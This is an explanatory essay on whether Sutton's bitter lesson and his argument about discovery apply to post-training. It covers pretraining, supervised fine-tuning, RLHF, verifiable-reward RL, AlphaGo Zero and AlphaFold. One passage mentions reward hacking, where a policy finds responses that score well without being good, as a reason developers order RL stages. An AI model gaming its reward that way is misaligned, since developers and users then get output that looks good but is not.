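# Does Sutton's bitter lesson cover post-training as well as pretraining?

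## How language models are pretrained and post-trained

The bitter lesson is Rich Sutton's claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that grow stronger with computation have in the long run beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton, a computer scientist and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the claim in a short 2019 essay. In a 2026 talk, he argued that generative AI that learns only from examples cannot make discoveries, because discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention. This means a system has to produce different candidates, find out which are good, and keep those. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he was referring to "ordinary" generative AI, meaning models that do not evaluate their own output.

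A Hacker News commenter replied that Sutton's argument seems to fit only the era of pretraining, when language models got most of their ability from predicting human text. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes it more likely to repeat those that score well. On its face, this process involves variation, evaluation and retention. Whether Sutton's argument still applies depends on what happens in each stage of training.

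### Pretraining

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are units of text, such as common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes two models that use a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. A model's weights determine what it computes. They are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights.

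Training starts from random weights, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, so the model's first predictions are close to random guesses. Developers then train the model on enormous quantities of text. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the tokens before it, and the training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token. The error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token.

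Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", and after the first five words the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.05. The loss at that position is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The algorithm works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves each weight a tiny step that way. Later in training the model may give "Paris" a probability of 0.6, for a loss of about 0.5. A probability of 1 would bring the loss to zero. Over a whole text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the losses add up:

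$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before position $t$. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the same objective with the sign reversed, as a log-probability to maximise. The formula uses only the probability of the actual next token. If the text had contained "Lyon", the same formula would have pushed the model towards "Lyon".

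DeepSeek pretrained its two V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. A pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers. The result is a base model. It has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions like it.

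### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training is all the training between the base model and release. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the pretraining loss and changes the text. Developers collect prompts together with responses of the kind they want, and the model trains to predict each response token by token:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

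with $x$ the prompt and $y$ the response. Formally, little separates this from pretraining. The sum covers the response alone, and someone chose the examples.

Models can also generate the examples used for SFT. *GLM-5* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, describes producing some of the model's SFT data by rejection sampling. In this method, a model attempts a problem repeatedly, and only attempts that pass a check go into the training set. This matters for Sutton's argument because it lets a model learn from tested attempts through a purely supervised loss.

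SFT can also teach a model more than the format of a helpful answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, compares its model after SFT alone with the public release of GLM-4.5-Air, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The SFT-only model scored 6.6 and 3.5 points higher on two years of AIME, an American mathematics contest, and 5.7 points lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two models differ in training data as well as method, so the comparison cannot rank SFT against reinforcement learning, but it is a reason not to credit reinforcement learning with every gain a model makes after pretraining.

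### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on scores for its own responses instead of on examples to copy. In RL terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from those probabilities, such as a page of working that ends in an answer or hundreds of commands typed into a software project. The training system assigns each rollout a reward, a number for how good it was, and then updates the weights to make high-reward rollouts more likely.

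For example, a model might make eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 42 and get it right twice. The update makes the two correct attempts more probable and the six wrong ones less probable, and the updated model then generates the next batch. The model trains on its own text and a numerical score for each attempt, without being shown a correct solution.

The source of the reward varies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, on those preferences, and use its output as the reward for many rollouts that no person reads.

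In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program determines the reward by comparing the model's final answer with a known one, running its code against a test suite, or passing its proof to a proof checker. This works well for mathematics and programming but is of little use for tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a wedding speech.

(Some preference training involves no RL at all. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, fits the model straight to pairs of better and worse responses, without new rollouts.)

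RLVR is the newer of the two RL methods. According to Andrej Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), all the laboratories began 2025 with the same stages: pretraining, in place since about 2020, then SFT and RLHF, both in place since about 2022. RLVR was added that year. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) introduced it. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues, calls RLVR the key to the success of such models. DeepSeek's researchers also found that a round of SFT before the RL fixed faults in the model and improved its results. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits that finding with making SFT followed by RL the dominant recipe. By the end of 2025, essentially every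 major developer had released a reasoning model, according to Sebastian Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* (2025).

In a passage quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's review of the year, Karpathy writes that the new stage, RLVR, gave so much capability for the money that it absorbed computation originally meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size in 2025, while their RL runs grew much longer. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at run time, when people use the finished model. If the Hacker News commenter is right, Sutton's description leaves out the part of training that drove much of the recent progress.

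### What a 2026 pipeline contains

The GLM-5 report is unusually full about its stages, and shows what "post-training" now covers.

| Stage | Text the model trains on | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 27 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books and papers | Next-token loss |
| Mid-training | About 1.55 trillion tokens, with more long documents, software repositories and synthetic agent transcripts | Next-token loss |
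| SFT | Selected conversations, reasoning and coding sessions | Next-token loss, skipping the erroneous steps |
| Reasoning RL | Its own attempts at mathematics, science, coding and tool use | Right or wrong, from a judge model or an automatic evaluation |
| Agentic RL | Its own attempts at software, terminal and search tasks | Checks built into each task |
| General RL | Its own responses, with human-written ones as anchors for style | A mix of rules, reward models and language-model judges |
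| Distillation | Its own responses | How far its token probabilities lie from those of earlier versions of itself |

Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Zhipu uses it at the end because each RL stage tends to weaken skills from the stage before, and distilling from copies of the model saved along the way can restore them.

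Karpathy's list leaves out mid-training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this stage prepares the model for RL and typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens, weighted towards science, mathematics and code. The guide cites an experiment in which one RL recipe greatly improved Qwen models but failed on Llama models, and attributes the difference to the reasoning-heavy text in Qwen's mid-training. RL could strengthen habits such as self-correction only where the model already had them. Zhipu also used mid-training to extend the length of text its model can handle from 4,000 tokens to 200,000, and its mid-training was several times larger than the guide's typical figure. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller open model, trained on 7.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and then about 100 billion in mid-training. Both teams count mid-training as part of making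 the base model. Like pretraining, it consists of next-token prediction on text that developers supply, so Sutton's argument applies to the two stages in the same way.

Post-training recipes vary more than pretraining recipes. Instella-MoE went through SFT, then DPO, then RL. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics, coding or instruction following, using SFT and then RL, and then distilled more than ten specialists into a single model. For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek replaced the reward model of classic RLHF with scoring guides and had the model itself grade rollouts against them, using only a small set of human annotations. This method fits neither the definition of RLHF nor that of RLVR, and the same is true of much current post-training.

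The Rufus-Air team ordered its RL stages by how easily a policy could hack each reward, meaning find responses that score well without being good. Reasoning and coding, whose rewards are hard to hack, came early, and RLHF came last. The larger order, with all the pretraining first and RL at the end, is partly a convention. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RLVR partway through the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt from about 2% to about 18%, and it often matched the full sequence of SFT and RL. The model was small and these problems were easy, and on harder ones the outcome depended heavily on what the pretraining text contained.

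The reports on GLM-5, Instella-MoE and DeepSeek-V4 come from developers who publish their models' weights. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that outsiders know much less about how the most advanced commercial models are developed. Those pipelines may differ in ways that matter to this report's question.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights at release. A user's correction shapes the rest of that conversation because it becomes part of the input, but it does not change the weights or carry over to the next conversation. To make a model retain something, developers train it further and release an update, or connect it to an outside database. Sutton also objects to this arrangement. In his 2025 interview with Sutton, *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel restates the objection in its strongest form: models that cannot learn on the job will need to be replaced however large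 they grow, and a system that could learn that way would need no special training phase. RL in post-training does not answer this objection, because it stops when the model is released.

### Two separate questions

Sutton's argument about discovery depends on the difference between copying examples and learning from evaluated attempts. This difference does not match the boundary between pretraining and post-training, since SFT is part of post-training but uses the same loss as pretraining. An answer that is correct for RLVR may therefore be wrong for SFT or RLHF.

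The commenter's objection also treats two separate questions as one. Whether post-training falls under the 2019 lesson depends on how far its results improve with more computation, and on how much of its success comes from knowledge that people put in by hand when they choose the tasks, write the checks and supply the worked examples. Whether it meets the 2026 conditions for discovery depends on whether the attempts are really new, whether the reward can distinguish good ones from bad, and whether the update retains the good ones. A method could pass one test and fail the other. For example, a developer might run a complete loop of attempts, scores and updates, but with rewards so laborious to write that more computers would hardly help. Pretraining looks like the opposite case, since it uses enormous amounts of computation but does not test ideas the model generates.

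## What the bitter lesson claims and how Sutton applies it to language models

In *The Bitter Lesson*, published on 13 March 2019, Sutton claims that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" because the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. Researchers tend to plan a project as if they will always have the computation they have now, and on that assumption almost the only way to improve a system is to build in more of what people know about the subject. But a little after a typical project ends, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform those that rely on built-in knowledge.

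In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton gives the rule of thumb that computation doubles every 18 months, or grows about a hundredfold in ten years. A chess program that searches through possible moves can use a machine a hundred times faster to look further ahead, but one that plays well because its programmers wrote good rules about pawn structure gains little from the extra speed.

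The essay rests on four histories.

| Field | What researchers built in | What won |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's special structure | Massive, deep search, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Human understanding of the game, to reduce the need for search | Search at scale, with learning from self-play |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep learning on huge training sets |
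| Computer vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features | Deep neural networks |

Sutton sees the same sequence in each field. Built-in knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher who supplied it. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach of scaling up search and learning. The lesson is bitter because the researchers who built in their knowledge wanted that approach to succeed.

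Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of scaling language models, calls the thesis overstated in *Game over for pure LLMs*. He summarises it as the view that progress has always come from scaling and never from hand engineering. Sutton's text is milder than that summary. He grants that human knowledge always helps in the short term, and that modern vision networks keep some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image.

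Sutton also argues that the contents of minds, such as ideas about space, objects or other agents, are endlessly complex, so researchers should not try to build them in. He says researchers should build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture that complexity.

### Two tests, and what counts as built-in knowledge

The essay suggests judging any training method by whether it keeps improving with more computation and whether it works without built-in human knowledge. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. The essay does not mention variation, evaluation or selective retention, which he later set as conditions for discovery.

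He also does not require a system to learn from its own attempts. The 1997 chess program hardly learned at all. The deep networks that succeeded in speech and vision mostly learned from examples that people had prepared, such as transcribed recordings and labeled pictures. This is supervised learning, and in 2019 Sutton counted it among the successes. Pretraining easily meets that standard. It applies one general loss to any text, without grammar rules written by linguists, and it can use enormous amounts of computation.

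However, Sutton says in the essay that he wants agents that can discover as people do, not agents that contain what people have already discovered. A base model contains much of what people have discovered, so whether it passes the second test depends on what "built in" means.

Anna Rogers, a researcher in natural language processing, addresses this ambiguity in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026). She points out that the essay is about knowledge that researchers put into their systems, which leaves out the knowledge in the training data. In her view, the comparison with chess and Go hides this gap. A program can generate any number of games, all equally informative, but someone has to write a text before a model can train on it. Training on another model's text still depends on human writing, because that model learned from it too. Rogers also describes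 developers choosing training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks, and compares this with the old practice of writing hundreds of language patterns by hand.

She argues well against calling language models a triumph of computation alone. But her argument is too broad as a reading of the 2019 essay, because the speech systems Sutton praised also needed people to supply their data. If using human data disqualified a method, two of his four examples would be in question.

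The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a broader version of the objection in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), six days after the essay came out. He argued that learning systems move human ingenuity elsewhere rather than remove it. People design the network to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, assemble the training set, and write what they want the system to learn into the labels. Brooks saw this as building in knowledge just as much as programming it directly, and he argued that a fair comparison has to count all the resources each approach requires, including human ingenuity. He added that Moore's law was slowing, and that some computer architects reported that the doubling time for a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty.

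The slowdown did not hurt Sutton's argument, because developers got more computation by running many chips at once rather than depending on faster single chips. This reliance on many chips also bears out Brooks's complaint that only very large companies could afford such training.

Sutton's answer on network design, which he gave to Sequoia Capital, is that the lesson allows for "fancy algorithms" as long as they scale with computation. A better network can meet that condition. Labels and other human-made training material are harder to reconcile with the lesson, because people have to produce more of them as the system takes on more tasks. Brooks's objection therefore applies to post-training wherever people write the tasks and the checks.

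### Sutton's verdict on language models

In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether large language models are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they clearly use massive computation, and can keep doing so up to the limits of the internet, but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to scale much better and eventually replace them, which would make language models another approach based on human knowledge that lost to a more scalable one.

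Sutton gave much the same answer at MIT on 13 May 2026. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he described language models as both an example of the essay's claim and a counterexample to it, and said "we just have to see" whether an opposing approach will supersede them.

That month he also posted a 26-word version of the lesson on X. He recalled it for Sequoia Capital in August as advice to researchers not to let human knowledge distract them, and to focus on methods that scale with computation, like search and learning. When Alfred Lin, one of the interviewers, added "Rather than scaling with data," Sutton changed it to "Rather than scaling with human input." The correction matters for post-training, where a model can produce plenty of data by practising against a proof checker. Under Sutton's wording, this is a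 problem only if each improvement needs more work from people.

In the same August interview he called language models both a positive and a negative example. Training on the internet let developers scale up computation enormously, but the internet is finite and the world is far larger than anything people have stored on it, so relying on human knowledge eventually holds the models back.

The interviewers asked whether synthetic data, training data generated by a program, would remove this limit. Sutton called it "a big mistake", since any generator describes a much smaller world than the real one. Khurram Javed, his former student and his co-founder at the start-up Oak Lab, asked who would decide which synthetic data was good if every engineer at the large laboratories went on holiday. This concern applies more to some kinds of training than to others. An engineer has to choose and tune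 a generator of synthetic textbooks, but once someone has written a proof checker, it can grade any number of attempts without an engineer's involvement.

Sutton's standard has changed since 2019. The essay criticises knowledge that researchers build into a system, while his later remarks also count the text a model learns from as human knowledge. The two are consistent if the lesson describes a pattern over time, in which a method based on human knowledge improves quickly, then plateaus, and then is overtaken by a more general one. But in that case nobody can yet say whether language models confirm the lesson, because their plateauing and being overtaken are still predictions. Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

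### Why not add reinforcement learning to a language model?

In 2025, Patel pointed out to Sutton that models trained with RL had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why the method shouldn't be extended to other fields.

Sutton's first answer was that mathematics is a special case. Working out the consequences of assumptions is like planning with known rules, and a model can have the goal of finding a proof. In the physical world, however, a system has to learn what its actions will lead to. Sutton thus conceded that RL can give a language model a goal in the domain where developers have used RL most successfully.

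Patel then asked why a language model could not be the starting point for learning from experience. According to Patel's transcript, Sutton replied that one could always start with human knowledge and add the scalable method later, and that there is "never any reason why that has to be bad". In practice, he said, it has always turned out badly, because people become locked into the human-knowledge approach and others with truly scalable methods then overtake them. He added that he was speculating about the cause.

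He also objected in principle, arguing that prior knowledge is an early belief about what is true, so there must be some truth to check it against. He sees none in next-token prediction, because a model that only imitates people has no goal that would make one response better than another.

Patel answered about a week after the interview came out, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He treats the mathematics gold medals and models' ability to write whole working applications as tests against the truth, and argues that RL could not have produced either without starting from a model of what humans write. He borrows a comparison between pretraining data and fossil fuels from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Fossil fuels will run out, but civilisation could not have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels, and using them did not lead it to a dead end. Patel agrees that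 a method starting from nothing will probably win in the end, and disputes only that starting from human data must keep developers from reaching it.

Rishabh Agarwal, a reinforcement learning researcher, argues more narrowly that the mistake was imitating human data, not using it. Go provides a test of both replies, because DeepMind built Go programs that imitated human players, programs that started with imitation and then used RL, and one that was trained without any human games.

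### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The early AlphaGo programs were trained in the same order as today's language models. DeepMind first trained a network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it with RL. During play, the program combined its networks with a search through possible sequences of moves. One version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and its successor beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

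AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and played only against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe the loop. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of who will win, $v$. The program then runs 1,600 simulated continuations guided by those outputs. The moves it visits most often in the search give a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which are usually much better than the network's own. At the end of the game the rules give the result, $z$, as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

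$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner, and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term works like the pretraining loss, except that the target is the moves the program's own search favoured instead of the token a person wrote. Each round of training therefore teaches the network to copy moves slightly better than its own, which makes the next search stronger.

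For comparison, the team trained an identical network with the human expert's move as the target, and gave the forecast of the winner a much smaller weight. This network learned faster at the start and ended up better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network still beat it within 24 hours of training. That supports Agarwal, because both networks learned by matching targets and the one trained on human moves fell behind.

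It is less informative about starting from human moves and then adding RL, which is the case that resembles post-training. AlphaGo Master is the useful comparison for that case, because this later program used the same network design, learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero but began from human games. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

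| Program | Start | Input features | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | Handcrafted | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | Handcrafted | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | Handcrafted | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Random weights | The stones on the board | 5,185 |

Human design accounts for much of AlphaGo Zero's often-cited 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee after only three days of training, as Brooks would expect. The two programs had different networks. When Silver and colleagues tested the design changes separately, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the networks for choosing moves and evaluating positions added about 600 more.

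AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11 and was rated 327 Elo points higher. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of starting from human games, because Master also kept the handcrafted features and hand-built playouts of the earlier program. The human games may account for all of the gap or very little of it. Master was still strong enough to beat top professionals 60–0 online.

RL took the program that started from human games well beyond human play, which supports Patel's point, but the program that started without them was stronger still, which supports Sutton's. Starting from human games also did not lock the laboratory into that approach. Two years after the win over Fan Hui, Google DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, which replaced the laboratory's earlier program trained on human games. One laboratory's experience cannot refute a claim about how a whole field tends to behave,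 especially when language-model developers have far more money invested in their approach. But Go is one of the examples in Sutton's essay, and there starting from human games delayed progress by at most a couple of years.

### Could a language model start from nothing?

AlphaGo Zero had an advantage that language models lack, because its programmers gave it the exact rules of Go. It could therefore simulate any sequence of moves and score every finished game. Even random play produces a winner, so the program could learn from its first game.

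A language model with random weights would be in a much worse position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular ten-token answer at random is 1 in $10^{50}$. Many tasks accept more than one answer, but the model would still almost never earn a reward, so RL would have almost no successful attempts to reinforce. Pretraining makes correct attempts common enough for RL to learn from.

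In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, present a system that started from human data as a model for the future. The system is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving program. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, and RL then produced a hundred million more through practice with a proof checker. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, Silver and Sutton date the start of their new era to AlphaProof. If producing a thousand proofs for every human one counts as learning from experience, then starting from human text cannot by itself disqualify RLVR.

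In August 2026, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", though in practice they have been enemies. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they like and that post-training is fine too. He said the big disagreement is over models that stop learning once people start to use them. But he does not think developers can build on today's models by simply switching on Oak Lab's methods, which train a network to learn new things without losing old ones. They would have to train a new foundation model from scratch.

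## The argument that discovery needs variation, evaluation and selective retention

Sutton made this argument in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a short talk he recorded for a SAIR Foundation workshop on AI, science and mathematics. The video went online at the end of May 2026. He starts with an old joke about a reviewer who calls a researcher's work both novel and good, then adds that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He thinks this describes most generative AI, including language models, image and video models, and newer methods for learning models of the world.

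His argument has four steps:

1. A generative model imitates its training examples, with some randomness. Its output is good where it follows the examples, because the examples were good, and new where it is random. It is never both at once.
2. Discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention.
3. Supervised learning leaves the model no way to evaluate at run time what it generates, and without evaluation there can be no selective retention.
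4. So a model that has only supervised learning cannot discover anything.

Sutton adds, a little more cautiously, that such a model arguably cannot create anything either, because creating something includes recognising its value.

He does not see the first step of the argument as a criticism of generative AI in most of its uses. People who ask for a summary don't want anything new in it, and an imitation can be very useful if it is faster or cheaper than the original. He thinks the limitation is serious only in science and mathematics.

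A person can do the evaluating. If someone asks a model for a dozen pictures and keeps the best one, Sutton counts the whole process as a discovery. He cares more about cases where results are judged against a clear objective, such as whether a move leads to checkmate or a line of reasoning completes a proof. He says AI will be fully autonomous only when the system itself has such an objective, and he ends by urging scientists to share their goals with AI.

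### Campbell, Dennett and Cziko

Sutton credits the idea of the three steps to Donald Campbell, Daniel Dennett and Gary Cziko. He claims as new only its application to modern AI, particularly the point that discovery is missing from backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight should change to reduce the loss.

In "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes" (1960), the psychologist Campbell claimed that every real gain in knowledge depends on trying things without knowing which will work, and keeping the ones that do. He argued that shortcuts that seem to skip this process, such as reasoning your way to an answer, are themselves the products of earlier trial and selection. Human writing records the results of a great deal of trial and error, so on Campbell's account, pretraining would give a language model many useful shortcuts,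 but going beyond them would still take new trials.

Campbell called variation "blind" but never required it to be random. The psychologist Simonton (2022) points this out in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, and admits that his own earlier work wrongly treated "blind" and "random" as equivalent. Campbell didn't define "blind" precisely, and later tried to replace it with "unjustified". Sutton likewise says that variation in practice is partly informed and partly blind.

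The law of effect is the psychological principle that animals tend to repeat actions that brought them a reward. In "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away" (1975), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that some version of it will survive because an explanation of intelligence must not assume intelligence at the start. A process that generates candidates and tests them can meet that requirement. He added that an organism can run the tests internally before it acts, so an inner test can partly replace an external judge.

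Cziko, an educational psychologist, made the broadest claim in his 1995 book *Without Miracles*. He argued that whenever something comes to fit its surroundings well, whether an organism, an antibody or a scientific theory, the fit comes from variation and selection. He denied that the environment can simply instruct a system. Supervised learning looks like a counterexample, since a network comes to fit its data because the error on each example determines how its weights change.

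The second step of Sutton's argument therefore has a long history but is not settled. Simonton, who defends Campbell's theory, describes half a century of sometimes heated argument over it, and reports that one eminent psychologist called it closer to a religious faith than a scientific theory. Sutton can avoid that dispute by defining discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention. His argument then depends on its first and third steps.

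### Can one output be both new and good?

Suppose a model has only been pretrained, and its training data contains no proof of a certain theorem. Someone asks it for a proof a hundred times, and one attempt is correct. That attempt is both new and good, so the first step of the argument is false as a claim about single outputs. The model learned from its data which steps tend to follow from which, and random sampling led it to a combination that nobody had written down. Several Hacker News commenters made this objection.

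Simonton offers a formula that makes the point more exact. He measures the creativity of an idea, from the point of view of the person who has it, as

$$c = (1 - p)\,u\,(1 - v)$$

where $p$ is the initial probability of coming up with the idea, $u$ is how useful it turns out to be, and $v$ is how far the person already knew that it would be useful. All three run from 0 to 1. Simonton defined them for human minds, but they carry over to the example:

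| Output | $p$ | $u$ | $v$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof the model has memorised | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A random string of symbols | Close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The correct new proof | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |

The first two rows are the two failures in Sutton's joke. The third shows that a random imitator could in principle produce an output that is both new and good.

However, the value of $v$ in the third row is also a problem for the model, which can't identify this attempt as the correct one. A user who reads one attempt at random has a 1% chance of seeing the proof, and may not recognise it. If the user adds a proof checker and runs a hundred attempts, the chance of finding at least one correct proof is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The weights and the quality of the attempts are the same in both cases, but only the second includes a way to identify a correct proof and keep it.

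Sutton's argument therefore holds best as a claim about processes, and some of the talk already reads that way. Sutton says that a novelty appears briefly and is lost "if its value is unrecognized", which implies that the model can produce something new and valuable. He also says that nobody can tell how creative an AI's story or picture is, because the internet is too big to search for whatever it might have drawn on. For the same reason, nobody could confirm that generative models never produce anything both new and good.

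### Does evaluation have to happen at run time?

The third step is about run time, but the systems Sutton lists as real discoverers get their evaluation at different points. His list includes AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaProof, AlphaFold, Claude Code, a ride-sharing company's system for assigning cars to passengers, and GT Sophy, Sony's program for driving simulated racing cars. The table compares five of them with a base model.

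| System | Evaluation during training | Evaluation at run time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | The result of each game | A search that estimates where each move leads |
| AlphaProof | A proof checker | A proof checker |
| GT Sophy | Rewards for driving well | None |
| AlphaFold | Distance from the known structure | The program's estimate of its own accuracy |
| Claude Code | Reinforcement learning on the underlying model | Compilers, tests and the user |
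| Base model | Probability given to the actual next token | None, unless someone adds it |

Sony trained GT Sophy by reinforcement learning. During a race, the finished network turns the state of the car and track into steering and speed without trying out and comparing alternatives. If discovery required evaluation at run time, GT Sophy would not belong on the list, so Sutton must count evaluation during training, at least when a system learns from its own attempts.

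RLVR then counts as discovery for the same reason. The discovery happens during training and the released model contains the results, just as GT Sophy found its racing lines before the race.

Sutton separately objects that a released model stops learning, but the three steps do not require learning after release. AlphaGo's weights did not change during its match against Lee Sedol, and Sutton still counts move 37 from that match as a discovery.

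Counting evaluation during training creates another difficulty, because pretraining also seems to involve evaluation. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Rothschild (2026) defines supervised learning as learning driven by evaluative feedback. He argues that a label is useful because it lets the training procedure measure and correct the system's performance. The label need not come from a person. In language modelling it comes directly from the text, and in other systems a long computation has to construct it. He concludes that supervised learning also powers game-playing programs. AlphaGo Zero partly supports this conclusion, since its network learned to match move probabilities from its own search.

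Rothschild is right about the mechanism, but "evaluation" means something different in pretraining than in AlphaGo Zero. The pretraining loss measures how much probability the model gave to a token that someone else wrote, and never scores the model's own continuations. In AlphaGo Zero, the target came from comparing the program's own candidate moves. It is therefore better to base Sutton's distinction on where the target comes from than on the type of loss. Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers is imitation, but supervised fine-tuning on the model's own attempts, after a checker has removed the wrong ones, includes variation, evaluation and selective retention.

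The claim that supervised learning leaves a model "no way" to evaluate its output is also too strong. Human text contains many corrections, reviews and marked exercises, and a model trained on them can assess its own answer when prompted. This assessment is a form of Dennett's inner test, and it counts as evaluation even if it is unreliable.

### The AlphaFold objection

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language processing, objected that Sutton's list includes AlphaFold even though it was trained mostly by supervised learning.

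The way AlphaFold 2 was trained supports him. The system, which DeepMind described in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It was trained mainly on structures that scientists had already determined in the laboratory, and the main loss measured how far the predicted atom positions were from the real ones. The network also learned to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, much as a language model learns to predict missing words. DeepMind did not use reinforcement learning to train it.

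One part of the training does resemble Sutton's three steps. DeepMind used a trained version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences with unknown structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the laboratory structures. The released program can also run five trained versions of the network and rank their predictions by confidence.

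These steps don't make the argument sound, though. AlphaFold's ability to estimate its own accuracy also comes from supervised learning on laboratory structures. If ranking predictions by confidence counts as evaluation, then supervised learning can supply evaluation, and the third step of the argument is false. If it doesn't count, AlphaFold doesn't evaluate its own candidates and doesn't belong on the list.

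The Decoder explains the list by saying that all the systems on it share an evaluation loop, but its examples are Go moves, mathematical steps and code. Sutton says only that the systems have "additional features". He says in the same talk that prediction alone will not lead to discovery, and AlphaFold makes predictions.

AlphaFold also counts against the first step. In a 2020 competition, the organisers compared its predictions with laboratory structures that had not yet been published, and many of the predictions were very accurate. These predictions were new to the program, and they were good because the network had learned something general from its examples. "Following the data" can therefore mean much more than copying, since a network can apply a learned regularity to a case that is not in the data.

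Sutton's conclusion is about supervised learning in general, so it does not depend on the source of the examples. A defender of Sutton could reply that AlphaFold learns from measurements of nature, while a language model learns from what people have written. That difference is real and fits his wider complaint about human knowledge, but it is only a difference in the source of the examples.

### What Sutton concedes

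In the recording, Sutton says that developers have augmented some language models so that they are more than generative AI and no longer rely on supervised learning alone. He adds that the limitation applies to the extent that they still rely on supervised learning. A model with a small amount of reinforcement learning after a huge amount of pretraining would therefore be partly subject to the limitation, but he does not say how to measure the extent.

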